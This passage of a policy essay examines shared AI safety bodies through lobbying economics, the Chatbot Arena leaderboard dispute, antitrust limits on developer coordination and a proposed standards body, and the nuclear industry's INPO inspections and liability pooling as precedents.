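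Real members may spend much less. If two members compete and the threshold is worth 90 to one but only 30 to the other, they spend 22.5 in total, half what they would spend if both valued it at 90. Members that want the same threshold also free-ride on each other's lobbying, which reduces total spending. If two of the three members agree, and their choice is worth 90 to each of them, the pair spends 22.5 between them and the third member spends 22.5, for a total of 45. Members that meet every year may also agree to lobby less.

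They could spend more. If the biggest spender always won, instead of just having the best chance, three equal members would together spend the entire 90 on average.

The model covers only the money spent on persuasion, which it treats as wasted. It leaves out the harm from a bad threshold, which may be much larger and may fall on people outside the body. For a safety body, the waste would include the time of evaluation researchers, who are best able to argue about a threshold but could be looking for flaws instead.

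The body could avoid the contest by fixing the threshold for five years. Suppose this would cost 40, because some tests would become pointless and others would come too late. With a stake of 90, lobbying would use up 60, so fixing the threshold is still better. With a stake of 45, lobbying would use up only 30, so the body should leave the question open. In *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, Powell similarly argues that rigid practices that look inefficient can be the best response to people's efforts to persuade.

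### What AI developers would lobby for

Developers can lobby a shared safety body's board, staff and working groups. They can also lobby governments about whether the body should exist, which companies it should cover and whether the law should back it.

A threshold in voluntary guidance may be worth very little to anyone, but it could be worth a great deal, and members will fight harder over it, if they expect Congress to copy it into law. The White House accord mentions the possibility of turning its steps into law. Members may therefore start lobbying over a standard long before anybody has to obey it.

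The definition of a frontier model determines which companies have to take part. A company just below the threshold avoids the cost and delay of testing, but one just above it may be able to tell customers that its model has passed. 李 warns in his account of SAFA, the planned standards body, that this definition could become a new element of competition between companies.

The companies covered by a testing rule have conflicting interests in where its threshold is set. Suppose three developers' models score 60, 70 and 80 on a test of hacking ability. The first developer would like a threshold of 65, which requires testing for both rivals' models but not its own. The second would prefer 75. The third might argue for 85, so that no model is tested, or for 55, so that all three are. Each could probably find a respectable technical reason for its number.

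The choice of benchmark matters because a developer usually knows which tests its models do well on. A developer that helped write or fund a test may also have seen the questions, as OpenAI had with most of FrontierMath.

If SAFA accredits auditors, its rules will affect auditing firms as well as developers. A ban on auditors that do other business with the companies they examine would hurt large consulting firms. A requirement to have hundreds of staff would shut out small research groups. A developer that works closely with one auditor has a reason to favour rules that auditor can meet.

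### Eight months in a standards committee

There is little direct evidence of how much members of AI safety bodies spend on lobbying, but there is good evidence from another technical field that conflicting interests slow committees down. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards. As the internet became more commercially important between 1993 and 2003, the IETF took longer to agree on standards.

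Simcoe measured how commercial each committee was by the share of its participants who came from the private sector, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. To estimate how long a standard would have taken without a conflict, he used IETF documents that describe ideas without endorsing them as standards. These documents go through the same publication process, often in the same committees, but companies have less reason to fight over them.

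In Simcoe's 2010 manuscript of the article, each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight more months for a typical standard. The effect was larger where the underlying technology changed faster.

Some of this delay may have been useful. In Simcoe's model, committee members keep improving their proposals while they argue, so waiting can produce a better standard. They wait too long only if they have a private interest in which proposal wins and cannot cheaply compensate the losers. Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, describe another possible benefit: if supporters of better proposals hold out longer, a stalemate helps reveal the best one. An immediate random choice may still be better when the harm from delay outweighs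 this benefit.

The comparison with unendorsed documents is also limited because companies may have joined the committees with the hardest technical problems. A difficult standard may take longer to get right even when everyone wants the same thing, so some of the eight months could reflect that difficulty.

An eight-month delay might harm an AI safety body more than it harmed the IETF, since a threshold for one generation of models could be out of date by the time members agreed on it. On the other hand, companies have a strong reason to stay and argue over an internet standard because their products need it to work together, while a developer that loses an argument over a safety test can leave and still sell its model.

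Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer. Simcoe suggests that these authors were less able or willing to make concessions. A company can offer to license a patent or change its design, whereas a university researcher often has nothing to trade. An independent evaluator that proposes a strict test to a committee of developers might face a similar delay.

### An AI ranking that favoured large developers

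Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models that began in 2023 with academic sponsorship, gives some idea of how companies can gain unequal influence over a shared measurement. A user enters a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, so the ranking measures what users like rather than safety. Developers care a great deal about the scores, which journalists and customers follow.

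*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that a few developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's ranking. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

Private testing can raise a developer's score even if none of the versions it tests is better than the others. Suppose 27 equally good versions each receive a score with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average, an advantage that a developer submitting only one version doesn't get.

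Large developers also received more data about what users asked and preferred. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. When they trained a model on more Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found that the operator had retired 205 of the 243 models without announcement, and that the official list of retired models had only 47 names.

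Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete in the ranking. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer contests than competing closed models. Their interest in the result is a reason to check their claims, but it also explains why they investigated.

The operator, Arena, disputed much of the study. It replied that any developer could test as many versions as the system had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. Arena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had helped OpenAI or xAI test. It also put the benefit of private testing at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this benefit would disappear as new votes came in. It added that the experiment with extra data used a fixed set of 500 questions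 and an AI judge, which is quite different from the live ranking.

Some of the dispute was about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimated that open-source models received only 8.8% of the data. Arena objected that the official figure for open models was 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues count open-weight models separately, and their figures for the two categories add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

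Willison, a blogger who followed the dispute, was disappointed that Arena's first reply on social media did not address selective reporting. Arena said it published a score only for the version a developer released. But the developer could choose which version to release after seeing the private scores, and the public would never learn the other versions' scores.

Arena, then called LMArena, later changed some of its rules in a policy published in September 2025 (LMArena, 2025). The policy gives models tested before release a preliminary score until enough new votes come in, and it provides for a public list of retired models and a log of changes to the method. These changes address the unannounced retirements and should reduce the advantage of picking a lucky version. But the policy explicitly allows developers to test multiple versions, without the limit of about three at a time that Singh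 and colleagues had suggested. The operator also still gives the results of private tests only to the developer.

None of this shows that Meta, Google or OpenAI lobbied for favourable rules. Singh and colleagues thought design choices and concessions to large developers had accumulated gradually. A rule can favour large companies even if it is the same for everyone, because a company with 27 versions to test benefits more from unlimited testing than a company with one. A pooled evaluation body that let members repeat a safety test until they passed would have the same problem, with more serious consequences.

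### The contest over an American standards body

The three companies planning SAFA had first wanted a body with federal oversight. The Trump administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. That report relies on two unnamed people who had seen a draft.

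The reason the order stalled is less clear. Stan attributes it to weak support inside the administration, and 李 to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both accounts come from The Information's reporting, which again relies on unnamed sources. Both may be right, since officials could have withdrawn their support because the two executives objected.

Zuckerberg's general position is on record, since ETV Bharat reported Meta's argument that each company should take responsibility for its own products. The evidence that he lobbied the president is weaker, because Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, wrote only that he had "reportedly" advised Trump against a standards body.

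Huang's best-documented remarks address the warnings about AI more than the proposed body. At a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September, he called predictions of disaster "irresponsible" and said the idea that AI would destroy humanity was "not grounded on science". The Straits Times reported that Trump telephoned him while he was on stage. The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026) describes Huang as one of the president's advisers on AI. Tullock's model fits this sort of influence badly, because a company whose chief executive can speak to the president may not need to outspend anyone.

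The companies on the other side were organising too. *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, published by The Information, cites unnamed people who said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later. After the White House reportedly told them to agree among themselves first, the three turned to launching SAFA without federal oversight. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, still called on the government to establish formal safety standards and a regulatory body.

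On 29 September both sides signed the White House accord, which is much closer to what Zuckerberg had wanted than to a FINRA for AI. Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The timing and terms don't prove that Zuckerberg or Huang caused this result. The president had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", so he might have rejected a regulator anyway.

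Trump said he would consult the industry before naming somebody to oversee the accord, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). This gave the companies another chance to lobby, over the choice of their own overseer.

The supporters of a standards body also had commercial interests. The rules they write will affect their competitors, and the head of Cohere has accused them of forming a cartel. 李 reports that an unnamed participant in the Forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation to answer public concern, and that it may not solve the problem.

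### What lobbyists know

A standards body that refused to listen to developers would make bad rules. Developers know how their models behave, how much a test costs to run and where it gives false alarms, and some of this information is unavailable to anyone else. The hope of influencing a decision also gives them a reason to gather information. Laux, who studies how companies divide their investment budgets, describes a trade-off between encouraging managers to gather information and making the best use of it once they have it.

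The value of that information can exceed the cost of the lobbying. Suppose the right threshold is worth 300 more than the wrong one, counting everybody affected. Without evidence from its members, the body picks the right one half the time. If their evidence raises that chance to 80%, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 300 = 90, which is more than the 60 they spent in the Tullock contest. If they spend most of the money repeating themselves and the chance rises only to 60%, the expected benefit is 30 and the contest produces a net loss.

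Rivals can make one another's claims more reliable. The developer that wants a threshold of 65 has good reason to look for mistakes in the case for 75. Milgrom and Roberts accept that decision-makers can sometimes correct for bias when they know what each party wants, but think this correction fails when motives are mixed or the information is too complicated. For example, Congress depends on the armed forces for information about military spending, but cannot tell how much a request reflects real danger, rivalry between the services or somebody's career ambitions. Similarly, a developer that calls a safety test unreliable may be right about the test and also afraid of failing it.

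Competition among lobbyists helps a safety body least when they all want the same rule. If every developer prefers a two-week test to a two-month one, the body will hear plenty of evidence that two weeks are enough. Each member could explain what the longer test would cost it, but none would have a commercial reason to fund a study of what the shorter test misses.

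## When does safety cooperation restrict competition?

Developers that write a safety test together may make it too easy, because they all want to release their models quickly. They may also make it so expensive that newcomers can't afford it. Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, aims to stop rivals from colluding against customers or other firms. It can therefore protect outsiders from a shared safety body, but fear of it can keep developers from cooperating in ways that would make the public safer.

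### How a safety body can harm competitors and customers

Suppose the three developers that founded a safety body agree that every frontier model should pass a test costing $20 million. (All figures in this section's examples are invented.) A founder with $10 billion in sales would spend 0.2% of them on the test. A newcomer with $50 million in sales would have to spend 40%, and may give up. If the newcomer would have taken $100 million in profit from the founders, they spend $60 million on tests and are still $40 million better off, even if the test never finds a flaw. Their willingness to pay for an expensive test is therefore poor evidence that the test is useful. The test can keep the newcomer out only if customers, insurers or governments insist on it, since a private body can't force a newcomer to take it.

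Closed membership can also restrict competition. If the founders share warnings only among themselves and won't admit anyone else, outsiders are less protected against attacks.

A safety requirement can also favor the kind of product the founders sell. For example, developers of closed models might require every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release. This is a sensible safety feature, but developers that publish their weights could not provide it.

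A testing body needs to know when models will be ready, so its schedule can reveal commercial plans. A developer might be about to spend $30 million on releasing a model in January because it fears a rival will release one first. If the schedule shows that the rival won't be ready until April, the developer can save the money and let its customers wait, without either company promising the other anything.

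Finally, members may agree to delay their releases. If customers would gain $50 million a month from the new models, a three-month delay costs them $150 million. But if the delay cuts the chance of a $30 billion accident from 2% to 1%, it prevents an expected loss of $300 million. The delay is then worthwhile, although an American court might refuse to count the $300 million as a benefit.

### A boiler valve and a plastic pipe

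Members of standards bodies have used safety rules against competitors. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers, which most American states had adopted into law by the 1970s. One company, McDonnell & Miller, dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a version that included a time delay.

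A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller sat on the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay would comply, and the subcommittee's chairman suggested changes to the draft. ASME then passed the letter to the same chairman, whose reply implied that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

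In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable, even though ASME had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The two men could do so much damage because they appeared to speak for ASME, and the Court reasoned that liability would encourage ASME to watch its volunteers more carefully. A shared safety body would take the same risk if it let an employee of one developer decide whether a rival's safeguards met its standard.

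*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote at the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments routinely adopt. In 1980 the association considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring, which would have competed with steel ones. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting, and paid over $100,000 for their membership and attendance. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association found that the steel companies had circumvented its rules without breaking them.

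The steel company Allied Tube argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation. American antitrust law generally lets companies lobby governments, even for rules that would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court refused to extend that protection to Allied Tube's campaign, because the association was a private body whose members had commercial interests in its decisions. Members may still argue about a standard's technical merits, but developers that packed a vote at a private AI standards body could not count on immunity merely because Congress might later copy the standard into law.

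### Agreements judged by their form or by their effects

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of them under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices and, usually, agreements among rivals to limit output, are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering any justification.

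*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. The outcome would depend largely on what the companies promise. A court would view developers more favorably if they jointly funded safety research but each set its own timetable.

Safety may be a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. An association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. But he does not think developers can rely on that leniency.

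A company that slows down alone makes no agreement, so Anthropic's decision in November to delay its own training carries little risk under Section 1. A promise to pause if named rivals also pause would do much more to prevent free-riding but carry much more legal risk. As Felstead points out, the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause work also prove that the companies have an agreement.

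### What Congress protects

In 1984, Congress gave joint research some antitrust protection through what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), anyone who successfully sues over the activities described in the notice can recover only actual losses, instead of the three times their losses that antitrust plaintiffs normally receive.

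Suppose a developer would gain $20 million from a joint research project, but its lawyers see a 5% chance that it will have to compensate somebody for $200 million in losses. With triple damages, the expected cost is 5% of $600 million, or $30 million, so the developer stays out. It would join if it faced only single damages, because the expected cost would then be $10 million.

The Act covers joint testing and the exchange of research results. It generally excludes sharing information about prices, sales or marketing that the research does not require, as well as agreements on how members market their own products. The Act could therefore cover a shared laboratory, but it probably would not cover an agreement among the laboratory's members not to release their models before June.

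In 2004 Congress extended the protection to organisations that write voluntary standards, if their procedures are open, balance different interests, allow appeals and aim for consensus. The extension does not cover the companies that help these organisations write a standard, so they still face triple damages, while members of a research venture can have their liability limited to single damages.

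If SAFA, the planned standards body, qualified for legal protection, its own funds would be safer, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would face the same legal risk as before. A body that the three companies governed alone might fail the requirement to balance interests. Holland & Knight concludes that existing laws of this kind offer "only partial protection".

### When lawyers advise against cooperation

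Developers may not pursue a safety project, even a legal one, if they fear years in court more than they value the project. Felstead points out that private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

Hua and Belfield (2021) examined this problem in *AI & Antitrust*, well before it became a political dispute. They reviewed forms of cooperation that researchers had proposed for AI developers and asked how each might conflict with competition law. They concluded that careful design could reduce much of the conflict, so companies should consider the law when they plan a project, before anyone objects.

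It is hard to tell how much cooperation the law has prevented. Felstead argues that legal uncertainty discourages safety work, but he gives no example of a project that lawyers stopped. The law has evidently not stopped the Frontier Model Forum's members from exchanging jailbreaks, or OpenAI and Anthropic from testing each other's models. It may have a much larger effect on an agreed slowdown, because lawyers have the most reason to object to that.

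### The European Union

EU law also covers concerted practices, in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior Commission official, discussing pricing software in March 2026, reaffirmed that proof of such practices or of an exchange of information can be enough to establish a violation. Rivals that told each other their release dates could therefore break the law even if none of them promised to delay a release.

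Companies can defend a restriction if it brings benefits that consumers share, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The Commission's guidelines treat standards bodies fairly favourably if anyone can join, they work openly and they do not force companies to use the standard.

EU leaders have sent mixed signals about slowing AI development. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in September that she would invite frontier developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", Fladgate reported. But the EU's top antitrust official said competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

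### Four activities, from warnings to a pause

The grades below are rough estimates for the United States. No court has ruled on any of these activities among frontier developers, and the details of an arrangement could change its grade.

| Activity | Legal risk | Main reason | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of attacks | Low | Federal agencies have said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to cause concern | Details of customers, costs or unreleased products |
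| Running common tests | Low to moderate | Members can save money and learn more while still competing | Refusing to test outsiders' models, or charging them more |
| Setting common release thresholds | Moderate if each developer decides what to do about its score; high if all promise not to release a model that fails | The threshold may limit what customers can buy | Penalties for releasing a model anyway |
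| Agreeing on a pause | Very high | A court may treat it as an illegal limit on output | Fixed dates and mutual enforcement |

A 2014 policy statement from the Justice Department and the FTC offers reassurance about sharing attack reports. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covers technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not prices, output or business plans. Model capabilities and release timing are closer to competitively sensitive information. The Forum's exchange of warnings about dangerous capabilities therefore carries more antitrust risk than its exchange of jailbreaks, though neutral staff could reduce that risk by removing details of unreleased models before passing a warning on.

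A common test carries more legal risk once members tie their releases to it. If two developers promise not to release any model until a shared body has tested it, each gives up some freedom to compete, even if both expect their models to pass. They could instead publish the results and let each company decide whether to release, which would be legally safer but would do less to stop a reckless release.

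Felstead applies the same reasoning to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models. This raises little antitrust concern if each company decides for itself whether to stop. It is harder to defend if every company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, because one company's failed test still halts similar work at the others. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most antitrust risk.

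### Amodei's request for a waiver

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay Anthropic's chief executive published on 12 September, proposes that frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on "unchecked AI progress". It acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Amodei wrote that the government did not have to join the discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

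Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" before starting work. His colleague Chris Lehane also thought the three companies could talk about safety without a waiver, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less than this suggests. Developers can probably discuss attacks and test methods under existing law, as OpenAI says. But Amodei also wanted to limit the pace of progress, which could mean restricting computing power or the use of AI to build better AI. A waiver that covered only "conversations" would be too narrow for such limits, because the main legal risk comes from what the companies agree to do afterwards.

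On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The request may have grown over time, or different companies may have asked for different things.

Four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September. They claim that the companies reduced the value of the subscriptions by agreeing to slow development. Much of their case rests on the public support that the heads of the other developers gave Amodei's essay on 12 September. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers said competition made it hard to slow down alone. The plaintiffs do not object to each company choosing independently to slow down, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic,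 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Public support for an idea is weak evidence of an agreement, and Amodei's request for a waiver suggests he thought some of the coordination could not yet go ahead. But the lawsuit came six days after the essay, so a developer's lawyers have good reason to treat the legal risk as real.

### A cartel, or capture?

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, made the cartel charge. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" write them. Cohere competes with those companies, so he has an interest in weakening their position.

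A cartel is an agreement among competitors to limit competition, while regulatory capture means that companies get the government to make rules that serve them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he argued that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said it would delay models and put the United States at a disadvantage against China (Fortune, 2026). If competitors ran the testing office, they might also decide whose model was tested first.

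FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson linked the two charges on 15 September, when he said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was speaking for himself and did not name Anthropic. Regulation could create "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and an exemption would let the companies protected by those barriers compete less with one another. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, adds that heavy compliance costs would fall hardest on new companies.

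Ferguson's argument is strongest when a company asks for both a slowdown and regulation. A slowdown alone would protect the leaders poorly, because it would give Cohere and other developers time to catch up. The leaders would benefit more from a law that slowed everyone or made newcomers pay for expensive tests. Customers could lose in either case, because they would wait longer for better models.

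In their *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose giving the safety talks a proper structure instead, until "real leadership arrives in Washington". On this view, developers should have rules for how they talk but no immunity for the agreements they reach.

### What the agencies have done

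The Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint public inquiry in the first half of 2026 into whether to issue new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Several commenters asked the agencies to protect safety work among AI developers. In September, Stanley Woodward, who was then running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". The Division was considering guidance on AI safety, but it had lacked a permanent head since February. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that President Trump nominated Adam Candeub for the post in July.

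Developers can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a planned project, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Neither prevents a private lawsuit, though according to Mondaq, agency guidance could help persuade a court. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller reports that a lawyer at the firm V&E argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests.

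Neither agency seems to have issued guidance specific to AI safety by mid-November. On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of antitrust experts, most of whom were still asking for such guidance. Nearly all opposed an exemption written by Congress. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that limited competition, and another doubted that today's agencies would do the job well. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the experts, so readers cannot check whom they work for.

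Amodei's proposals for legislation, also published in November, could avoid the problem. If Congress ordered every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold, the developers would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement. Felstead notes that this would remove most of the antitrust risk. It would not address Sacks's objection, because a law that favours the largest developers can exclude newcomers more effectively than any private standard.

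### Telling a fair cost from an unfair one

A drop in the number of new developers would not show that a safety test was unfair, because a good test should keep some dangerous models off the market. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August Ferguson described competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling. If newcomers became scarce after a test was introduced, investigators would have to find out whether it had kept out dangerous models or safe ones that threatened the founders' profits.

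Offering free tests to a randomly chosen half of the small developers could show whether the $20 million fee keeps out safe competitors. Suppose ten developers get the offer and four of them would not have paid the fee. If those four pass as often as the founders do, the fee was keeping out safe competitors. If three of the four fail because their models have serious flaws, the test is catching unsafe models, although the fee may still be too high. With so few developers, one lottery would give only a rough answer, but it would be better than asking the founders.

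A cheaper test may protect the public almost as well. If the $20 million test catches 90 of 100 serious flaws and a $2 million version catches 85, the founders are asking each newcomer to pay another $18 million to catch five more. That requirement could be reasonable if those five flaws would let a model help somebody build a biological weapon, but it would be hard to defend if they would only make a chatbot rude.

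The history of a rule can also reveal its purpose. ASME's reply about time delays came soon after Hydrolevel had won a customer from the dominant firm. A threshold is similarly suspect if the founders move it just after a competitor's model catches up with theirs, with no new evidence of danger. A threshold is more credible if the founders set it before they knew whose models would fail, especially if it then delays one of their own models.

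The case for a waiver also needs evidence. Developers could describe a specific project, explain which part their lawyers think is illegal, and ask the Justice Department to review it. If the Department objected to a project that clearly reduced danger, or took so long to answer that the project became useless, Amodei's case for a waiver would be much stronger. If it approved the project quickly, developers would have little reason to ask for more than guidance for similar work.

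## Why have some bodies run by competitors lasted?

Some shared bodies survive free-riding, lobbying and disputes over control. American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants for over forty years, and a private association has supervised American brokerages since 1939. Each has had a different kind of strong outside support, and AI developers have little of either kind.

### Inspections by other nuclear operators

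In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident helped persuade the industry to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO and helps pay for it, and the utilities' chief executives dominate its board, so it is a shared safety body much like the Frontier Model Forum.

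The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is large, with a budget of about $110 million a year and a staff of about 375, some of whom utilities lend it for 18 to 24 months at a time. These figures come from the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. But INPO wrote the part of the report about itself, so its praise for its own methods needs independent support.

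Each plant hosts an evaluation about every two years. A full review team has usually had 18 to 25 members, including experts from other plants. They watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and examine maintenance, training, radiation protection and management. They compare what they see with INPO's standards, which often go beyond what the law requires, and rate the plant from 1 to 5.

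INPO gives the results to the utility's chief executive in person but doesn't release them to the public. Members must keep INPO's reports inside their own organisations and may not use them for competitive advantage. INPO argues that staff will speak frankly only if they trust inspectors to keep what they say private. That is plausible, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether INPO is strict.

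Much of the pressure on a weak plant comes from other chief executives. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes a meeting about the evaluations that chief executives must attend. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

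If a utility ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. INPO cannot close a plant, but as a last resort it can suspend the utility's membership.

### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, showed the limits of this pressure. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining and told the utility's two top executives. A year later the inspectors gave the plant the lowest rating, 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low". The executives were defensive, so INPO sent another letter and a follow-up team, and Pate met the executives privately. By October 1986 the plant had improved slightly, and INPO raised its rating to 4.

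Five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. Witnesses told the utility's investigators that operators had played video games and had rubber-band fights in the control room, and that everyone there had once been asleep at the same time. INPO had repeatedly criticised supervision at the plant, but Pate's chronology does not mention sleeping operators until the shutdown.

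Six General Electric engineers reported it. The utility had hired them in late 1986 to work alongside its operators and make the operators more professional. The engineers told the utility's management first, and when that failed they went to the NRC. The NRC had missed an earlier opportunity in 1985, when one of its inspectors saw an operator dozing at the controls and charged no violation, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the activist group Three Mile Island Alert.

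After the shutdown INPO became much more forceful, but the utility's managers kept resisting. In September 1987 INPO again rated the plant 5, and the same month the utility's chief operating officer disputed INPO's conclusions. In December he let INPO see the internal investigation only after a long argument. On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the head of the board committee overseeing the utility's nuclear work. Pate called the crews' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and said overall responsibility lay with the corporate nuclear organisation. He noted that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, but that apparently nobody at head office had faced any consequences.

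Pate also asked the utility to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin sent it to the NRC for Philadelphia Electric later that month (Austin 1988). He accepted that senior management was fully responsible, but thought the letter raised no new substantive issues.

INPO identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but its private warnings to the chief executive did not fix it. The government had to order the reactors shut down. Philadelphia Electric then needed the NRC's approval to restart them, which gave its board a strong reason to listen to INPO.

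The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic are there every day, like the General Electric engineers and unlike INPO's visiting inspectors. But the engineers could report what they saw to an agency with the power to close the plant. No American agency has a comparable legal power over AI models.

### Paying for another operator's accident

Nuclear operators share the cost of accidents partly through a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to the plants themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires at least $1.06 billion of this insurance at each reactor site, and only NEIL currently provides it, according to the commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

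NEIL is a mutual owned by the operators it insures, so a large claim by one uses up money that belongs to all of them. Its members have therefore told INPO to send NEIL its evaluation reports. The results affect what each member pays for insurance, so a bad rating can cost a utility money even though the public never sees it. This arrangement was not enough at Peach Bottom, which kept running for more than two years after Philadelphia Electric instructed INPO in November 1984 to send NEIL its reports.

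The second arrangement covers harm to the public. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each site carries $500 million of ordinary liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, all the operators pay the rest in equal amounts per reactor, up to about $158 million for each reactor. Economists would call this a retrospective liability pool, because the operators pay into it only after an accident. With 95 reactors, the pool could raise about $15 billion.

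Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. Under the Act, insurance pays the first $500 million, and each of the 95 reactors owes an equal share of the remaining $9.5 billion, or $100 million. A company with ten reactors in other states would owe $1 billion for an accident it did nothing to cause. The Act limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the company would pay for a little over four years.

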